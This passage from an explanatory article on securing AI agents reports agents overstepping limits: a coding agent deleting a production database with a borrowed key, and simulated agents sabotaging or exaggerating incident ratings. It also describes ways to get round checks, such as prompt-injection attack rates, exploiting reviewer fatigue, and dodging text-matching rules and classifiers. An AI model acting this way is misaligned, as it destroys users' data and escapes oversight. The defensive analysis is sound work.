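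Anthropic commissioned the test but had no access to the scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. This could have made the test harder for the newer Claude models, if they share its weaknesses, or easier, if Anthropic had since trained those weaknesses away. Nobody adapted the attacks to the models being tested, although a determined attacker would. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time the results appeared.

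If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at the usual 95% level. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If only the scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%, and it applies only to attacks of the kind tested.

Other tests give the same ranking but different attack success rates. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) gives 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

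A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The observed rate was 20.0%, which suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who finds an easy one can use it again.

The companies' own figures are harder to compare because they come from different tests. VentureBeat shows that Anthropic reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark and an internal browser test, while OpenAI uses an internal test of its connectors to other services. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so current attack success rates may be lower.

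### Trained robustness or guarantees by design

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL's separation brought no security benefit and lowered the model's task completion rate by 13 percentage points. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against the same model in 20.8% of cases within 15 attempts. A perfect score may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to the model's resistance. Peters-Gill and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model they tried.

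The case for training is that it works where nobody can write the plan in advance. An agent investigating an unfamiliar bug has to read the report to decide what to do next, so separation makes the agent much less useful. Training also helps with attacks that separation permits, since a robust model is less likely to return a false "yes". A company that finds CaMeL too restrictive may also turn it off and lose its guarantee.

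The case for design is that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.09% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who sends a thousand different emails has about a 60% chance that at least one works. After 6,000 attempts against one system had failed, Willison (2026) wrote that this gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved, and Schneier thinks prevention is impossible in general but increasingly successful in specific cases.

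A guarantee built into a system's design holds however the attacker words the email, but it covers only what the design controls. Without policies, CaMeL controls only the set of possible steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and that developers should build narrower agents.

This advice suits the refund desk, which needs only three outcomes and a few values from each email. The shop can fix the steps, restrict the answers and take the price from its database while giving up almost no functionality it uses. It should still choose a robust model to read the emails, because that model decides which branch runs. If an injection succeeds, the attacker gets back at most the price of something they bought, but the design doesn't stop them from trying again with their next order.

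## Approval by a person or by a second model

When an agent has to choose its own steps, a company can still check each action before it is carried out. An employee can answer approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse a single action. The company can also leave the decision to a second model, using an action classifier like the one in Claude Code.

### When a person can step in

A cautious shop could ask an employee to approve every action that changes something. For the cracked lamp, the employee would get one prompt for the refund and another for the email to the customer. Each prompt gives the employee a chance to stop a mistake, but somebody has to be there to answer it, and it usually shows only the next step.

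An employee can also approve a plan. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode can read files and run commands to explore, but it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves its plan. Approving a plan would suit the batch of faulty lamps, because a plan to "refund each customer's latest order" would show the manager the mistake before the script repeated it for every customer. But the agent may still depart from the plan after the manager approves it.

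Another option is to request approval only for certain actions, such as refunds above 200 euros. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can also hand a step over to a person, who can change its values before it runs. An employee who spots a mistaken refund of 93.90 euros could then correct it to 39.90 instead of refusing it.

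Finally, an employee can review the work afterwards, for example by reading the day's refunds. This interrupts nobody and can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single prompt, but it comes too late for any payment the shop can't get back.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that software developers use a mix of setting limits in advance, watching the agent while it runs and reviewing its work afterwards. They also found that developers' scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, so the same person may not always read a request with the same care.

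### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of the prompts for single actions, up from the 93% it had reported in March. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will also approve 97%, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with safety. The sessions that start with checks off and users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell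 commands automatically. Many of those rules cover every command that starts Python, which can do almost anything.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If an employee approves 50 refunds in a row, the shop shouldn't conclude that the employee wants the next 50 to go through without review.

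The number of prompts also affects how well a person reviews each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates this with a simulated reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C)),

where l is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of them by the 50th, and only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

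Turan applied an assumed curve for reviewer fatigue to 125 deliberately difficult actions, each with a risk score from a language model. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% of actions went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them skipped review. These results follow from the assumed curve and aren't measurements of real people, but they show how harmless requests can let dangerous ones through by using up the reviewer's attention.

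An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time under a policy that sent most routine actions to the reviewer. At the refund desk, someone could send dozens of small, genuine-looking complaints before a large false one.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

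Anthropic described the largest test comparing people with a classifier in its August announcement. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

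They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Person blocked | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Adding an inattentive person made almost no difference in this test.

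People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but some of it may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own systems, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An engineer who sees a command to delete the company's database has much more reason to stop and read. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably makes them easier for a classifier to catch than an action that is harmful only because the user didn't want it. The announcement doesn't give figures for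 how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a careful employee would stop a bad refund. But a gap of 75 percentage points is large and good evidence that routine prompts offer weak protection when people are in the middle of other work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged all of them. With manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of these flagged sessions. With the classifier, it did so in 2.4%.

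These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the software flagged 1,000 of those with manual approval and 3,000 of those with the classifier. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 classifier sessions would be harmful, making harm slightly more common with the classifier. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have kept it because their work was riskier. The comparison is compatible with the classifier being safer, but it adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

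### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, described the classifier as a compromise between asking about every action and skipping the checks. Current versions use auto mode by default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. Each action goes through checks in a fixed order, and many actions never reach the classifier.

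The harness first compares the action with rules that the user or the company has written. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier. The harness then approves most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the agent's working folder, except for certain protected files. Developers can usually review and reverse such edits with their ordinary tools. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

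An agent can easily bypass a rule by accident if the rule matches the text of a command. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires a person's approval for any command beginning with `git push`, which publishes code. If the agent puts an option between the two words, the command does the same thing but no longer matches the rule. A check inside `issue_refund` avoids this problem.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except those that only look something up. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that omitting the explanations prevents them from influencing the classifier toward a bad decision, and that omitting the results keeps hostile text in a file or web page out of its input. When Anthropic tested the classifier with both included,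 it was worse at catching overeager actions.

Leaving out tool results also removes useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. The same design would work badly at the refund desk without changes, because the customer's email would be a tool result. The classifier would receive a refund for order 48213 but nothing to show whether the customer had mentioned that order. The shop could add a few facts from its own database, such as the price paid and the owner of the order. Anthropic's harness does something similar before commands that could discard unsaved work. It checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier.

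As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier worked in two stages. In the fast stage, the model answered with a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. The action ran if the model allowed it. Otherwise, the slow stage gave the model the same text again and had it reason before deciding. Most actions passed the fast stage, so the slower, more expensive reasoning was seldom needed.

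The classifier is instructed to treat anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorised. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked whatever the user writes. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, like "don't push". But the harness may drop such a limit when it condenses a long conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

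When an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, the classifier checks the task before the second agent starts, each relevant action while that agent works, and the work and final report at the end. The first check matters because the second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so everything in the task looks authorised. If the classifier flags the finished work, the first agent still gets the report, but with a warning at the top.

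When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user. If an unattended run had no user to ask, Anthropic's harness ended the run in March, but by November it refused the action and let the agent carry on. The newer behavior avoids throwing away hours of work over a false alarm, but it gives a persistent agent more chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

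Model-written code weakens the check in another way. In a mode that lets Claude Code's agent call its tools from a script, the classifier checks the script once before it runs and doesn't check the individual calls. It would therefore approve or block the lamp script without access to the amounts.

### What the error rates mean

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the rates for the fast stage alone and for the whole system.

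| Test | Fast stage alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage removed most false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions. At a rate of 0.4%, about 40 of the ordinary calls would be blocked needlessly. In most of these cases, the agent would only have to try again.

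The 17% is about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions at Anthropic in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss a larger share of those.

The 17% is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses, and the 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 20 dangerous ones. At these rates, the classifier would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and miss three, and it would also block 40 harmless ones. About 70% of its blocks would be false alarms, even though it rarely blocks a harmless action.

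In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. The students' disagreements in DelegationBench suggest that people find such cases hard too.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, reported that the system missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous operations scenarios. This workload was very different from Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

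Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. The 7%, the 17% and the 11% from the experiment with testers come from different sets of actions, so they don't form a trend.

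Whether such rates are good enough depends on what the user would do otherwise. Anthropic wrote in March that missing 17% was a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully. It has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Judging an action by its effects

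A classifier that reads only a command can miss harm in the code that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, a common command for removing temporary files. A file in each project defines what the command deletes, so in some projects it could delete all the source code.

A system called Caper runs each command before deciding whether to keep the changes it makes. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, turns off the network and runs the command. It then gives a second model a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason for the rejection.

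The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task was paired with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in the same harness, the figure fell to 6.9%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with models from other companies, both as the agent and as the classifier, so the result is better evidence about the method than about Anthropic's product.

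Stricter instructions wouldn't solve the problem, because without the report of effects, Caper's own approver couldn't tell the harmless twins from the dangerous versions and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When a model predicted the effects, harm fell but the false-alarm rate didn't change. With observed effects, the rate fell to 1.0%. A typical approval took about three seconds, roughly the same as without the report.

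A trial run can't undo an email or a payment, so the lamp script would need dummy versions of the email and payment services. A person or a model could then easily spot the chair among the lamps in a list of the resulting refunds. A malicious tool could still work normally during the trial and do damage later, and Wu and colleagues didn't test that attack.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also decide in advance which actions to allow, which should reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, including sorting the morning's email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other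 seven were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

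| Group | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model passed on some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules made protection worse. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. The 14-point gap between them and the group with the model was less certain, because it was no longer significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

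Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision until an action came up. When the prompts appeared, participants approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking any authorised action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

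The reason for the higher approval rate is unclear. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, or those who chose "ask" may have been more willing to approve such actions anyway. The day was simulated, nobody could lose real money, and four broad categories leave little room for exceptions. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

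In the group with the model, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. When a classifier refers doubtful cases to an employee, safety in those cases depends on the employee's decisions. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control, so a shop can't judge its approval system by how safe its staff feel.

For the refund desk, rules with amounts and conditions should work better than a general rule like "ask before spending money". For example, the shop could always allow refunds of up to 200 euros to the original card, always refuse refunds to a new account, and ask before refunding larger sums. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

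### What a reviewer needs to see

People judge requests better when the approval prompt contains the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only the file's history shows that the agent is about to break the user's instruction.

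The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
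| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") probably helped further, but the study was too small to be sure that it worked better than showing the full log. People refused slightly more safe requests as the prompts grew more detailed.

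These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had only 12 decisions to make and half of the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one bad refund in a hundred has less reason to stay alert. Even with the best format, the reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four.

A prompt asking an employee to approve a refund should show the complaint, the photograph, the item, the price paid, the relevant line of the returns policy and any earlier refunds to the same customer. These facts should come directly from the customer's email and the shop's database, because if the agent summarises them, a mistake in its reasoning can reappear in the evidence the employee uses to check it.

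### Which refund steps deserve a person's attention

At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing a thousand refunds would take more than nine hours, and the employee would tire long before the end. Reviewing the 30 most important would take about 17 minutes. The shop can choose them by asking how much a mistake would cost, whether it could undo the mistake, and whether a person is likely to notice it.

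A simple formula combines the three:

value of a review = p × L × c,

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss that the shop couldn't recover, and c is the probability that the reviewer would catch the mistake. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and a reviewer catches 76% of the mistakes, as in Hossain and colleagues' best format. Reviewing a refund of 39.90 euros then saves about 30 cents on average. If the employee costs 30 euros an hour, the review costs about 28 cents, so it barely pays. For a 900-euro sofa, the saving is almost seven euros. If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catches 13.6%, reviewing the lamp saves only five cents.

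| Step | Cost of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Can a person check it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Low by itself | Nothing to undo | Yes, but code does it better | None |
| Refund up to 200 euros that passes the database checks | Low | Seldom | Yes, from the email and photograph | A sample afterwards |
| Refund above 200 euros | High | Seldom | Yes, from the email and photograph | Before payment |
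| Refund to a new account | High, with a risk of fraud | Hardly ever | Only by contacting the customer | Before payment, or refuse |
| Script that refunds many customers | Very high | Seldom | Yes, from a list made in a trial run | The plan and the list, before payment |
| Change to the refund limit | Affects every later refund | The setting, but not the payments | Yes | Always beforehand |

An employee can judge whether a photograph shows a cracked lamp, but would probably overlook two swapped digits in an order number, which a database lookup catches every time. The shop should have the program check the number and ask the employee about the photograph. If no one can tell from the available evidence whether an action is right, an approval prompt adds delay but little protection, so the shop should gather better evidence or not let the agent take that action.

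Small refunds still need some review, because an error that costs five euros can occur hundreds of times. An employee could read 20 randomly chosen cases a day, after payment. If 2% of all refunds were wrong in the same way, the sample would include at least one on about one day in three, and almost certainly several over two weeks.

The shop can also measure how attentive its reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and keeping the decision away from anyone who benefits from an approval. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of complaints closed, for example, shouldn't approve large refunds. If reviewers start to miss the planted errors, the shop should send them fewer requests rather than tell them to concentrate, because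 a hundred similar prompts are hard to read attentively.

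## Limits on access, and ways to undo an action

Human and model reviewers will sometimes approve a bad action. A company can prepare for this by limiting what an approved action can reach and by making its effects reversible. In an April 2026 incident, an agent faced almost no such limits.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers used. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

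For this the agent needed an access key, a string that a program sends in place of a password. (Developers call it an API token, but it is unrelated to the tokens a model writes.) It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web domains, but it also worked for deleting storage. A single request deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

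Railway's account matches Crane's on the key and the request but differs on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway key has full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that more limited keys existed and that PocketOS's key had the widest access, though Railway's setup process didn't make the difference obvious. Crane also believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. Crane wrote the post before Railway had restored anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

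| What happened | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent read a key in a file unrelated to its task | A sandbox that contains only the task's files |
| A key for managing domains could delete storage | A key that permits only domain operations |
| A test task changed the live system | Separate accounts and keys for test and production |
| Railway's software deleted the volume at once | A waiting period before deletion |
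| The backups became unavailable with the volume | Backups kept elsewhere, under a different login |

According to Abdelwahab, Railway's narrower keys mostly limit which projects they can reach. A key for one live project might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to programs' requests and also delays the deletion of backups.

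Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that they tend to please the user. The list is a plausible answer to an accusing question, but nothing shows that it describes what led to the deletion. The list does support Crane's statement that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands, but those instructions didn't prevent this one.

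### Narrow and short-lived access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels. In the shop, the refund agent would have no function for changing the refund limit. It could issue a refund only at the step that calls for one, and only up to the price paid. An order lookup would return the item and the price but not the customer's address. If the agent handed the reply to a second agent, the second agent would get no refund function.

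Companies rarely limit an agent to the access it needs. An ordinary program has a known purpose, so its developer can list what it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a language model can carry out many kinds of task, so nobody can write one short list for all of them. Agents don't reliably restrict themselves either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

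Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, describes a case of broad access at the software project Cline. An agent whose only job was to sort bug reports had the same credentials as the system that publishes new releases. After a prompt injection compromised the agent, somebody published an unauthorised package that affected a tool with millions of users.

The main drawback of narrow access is that it blocks some legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends measuring blocked attacks as well as wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users. These problems should be minor at the refund desk, where the tasks hardly vary, and greater for a general-purpose assistant.

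A forgotten key can do less damage if it expires. PocketOS's key, which Railway (2026) described as long-lived, was still valid when the agent found it. In *SafeHarness* (2026), the harness issues each tool a key with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. But a long job can fail partway through if its key expires.

The server also has to record which single-use approvals it has already accepted. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewound an agent to a point before it had used an approval. When the server checked only the approval's digital signature, both attempts to reuse it succeeded. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

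A company can also keep keys out of the agent's reach. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent names a service, and a separate program adds the key and sends the request. With this design, PocketOS's agent would have found no key to copy. But an agent can misuse a key it never sees, so the separate program would also have had to refuse the deletion.

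### Sandboxes and separate systems

A sandbox limits the files and networks that a program can reach. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) run each of an agent's commands on a copy of the agent's working folder. The command can read the system files it needs, but it can write only to the copy. The sandbox blocks the network by default. If a tool needs the network, its requests go through a local program that allows only listed addresses. Copying a large folder takes time, and the agent can't download anything from an unlisted address.

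Keeping test and production systems separate also costs money, because the company has to maintain a second system that resembles the production one. The separation gives little protection if a key stored on the test system also gives access to the production system.

An action can stay inside a sandbox and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a cleanup command that deletes many files without leaving its permitted folder. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), software outside the model checked every deletion against a permitted area, and agents removed no file outside that area in 1,350 trials. When the target was inside the area, agents deleted it in 31 of 42 trials.

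The quality of the check also matters. In the same study, agents tried 34 times to delete files through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A check that only compared the text of the file path would have allowed all 34 attempts, while one that followed the link blocked them all.

### Caps on spending and speed

A cap limits the total damage without anyone having to know which action is wrong. If the shop's payment program pays out at most 15,000 euros a day, then

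largest possible loss = 15,000 euros × days until somebody notices.

The program should count all refunds together, because ten agents with separate caps could pay out ten times as much as one. A cap on speed works the same way and gives people time to react. Crane criticises Railway for having no such cap on destructive operations, but a cap wouldn't have helped PocketOS, since one request did all the damage.

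A cap on refunds can also block valid ones. After a faulty batch of lamps or a busy Christmas, the shop may reach its limit by noon even if every refund is correct. A careful fraudster can stay below the limit for months.

### Rules outside the model

Crane writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the software that receives the requests. Kanchi's November 2026 study tests how much such enforcement achieves. It distinguishes the actions a system permits an agent to take from the smaller set that somebody has assigned to it. An agent exceeds its assignment when it changes something through an action that is permitted but not assigned.

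In one simulation, two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating, though there was enough time for both incidents. Each agent's written assignment covered one incident, but its permissions covered the whole queue, so it could get ahead by lowering the other incident's rating.

Kanchi then added a layer that compared each request with the assignments. One version was a fixed rule that refused any request aimed at somebody else's incident, and the other used a smaller model as a judge. Each figure in the table is out of 40 runs.

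| Model | Crossed the line, no enforcement | Other agent missed its deadline, no enforcement | Missed with fixed rule | Missed with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule was certain to stop the crossings because it refused exactly what the study counted as a crossing. Almost all the missed deadlines disappeared too, which is the more informative result. The fixed rule added no noticeable delay, while the judge typically took 0.82 seconds per request.

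Agents could also get ahead by exaggerating the severity of their own incident. This stayed within their assignment, so neither version could stop it. A few agents did exaggerate under enforcement, which caused the one remaining missed deadline.

The refund desk has the same weakness if a rule relies on something the agent reports. Suppose the payment program pays only for damaged goods, and the agent fills in the reason for the refund. An agent under pressure to close complaints could write "damaged" every time, and the program would approve each payment. Kanchi recommends checking what agents report about their own work. The payment program could require a photograph of the damage from the customer before it accepts that reason.

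Kanchi designed the simulation to reward interference, so the rates don't predict what agents do in ordinary work. The assignments were also much clearer than an instruction like "settle this complaint". Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never crossed the line in 100 runs, although Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. When these models explained why they held back, they mostly mentioned harm or fairness and rarely their assignment, so they might cross the line where they expect no harm.

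In another simulation, three models crossed the line only when the harness listed the other agent's resources among the available actions. When the harness also stated the benefit and rewarded agents for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed the line in all 52 runs. A harness should therefore list only the actions that the task needs, even if another control would block the rest.

### What makes an action recoverable

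*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: somebody saved the complete earlier state, the person or program in charge can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A wrong edit to the shop's ledger can meet all three, but a refund fails the third once the customer receives the money.

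The researchers sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by how recoverable their effects are. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the strictest class, which includes anything that sends information to outsiders. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 stayed the same and most of the others moved to a stricter class.

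A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, note that some cloud services already offer this, and suggest that users approve the preview before the real run. For the script that refunds the cracked lamps, the preview would be a list of customers and amounts. The data can change between the preview and the real run, so the program should pay the customers and amounts on the approved list rather than run the script again.

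Delayed deletion, which Railway uses, gives people time to notice a mistake. It uses extra storage and may keep data that a customer has asked the company to erase. It also fails if nobody notices the mistake in time, and a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday evening can end before anyone is back at work.

Versioned storage keeps the earlier state after every change, but restoring an old version can destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer change a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit and erased the second writer's changes. A merge removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. The shop can avoid the problem in its ledger by adding a correcting line instead of restoring yesterday's file.

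### Retries that don't pay twice

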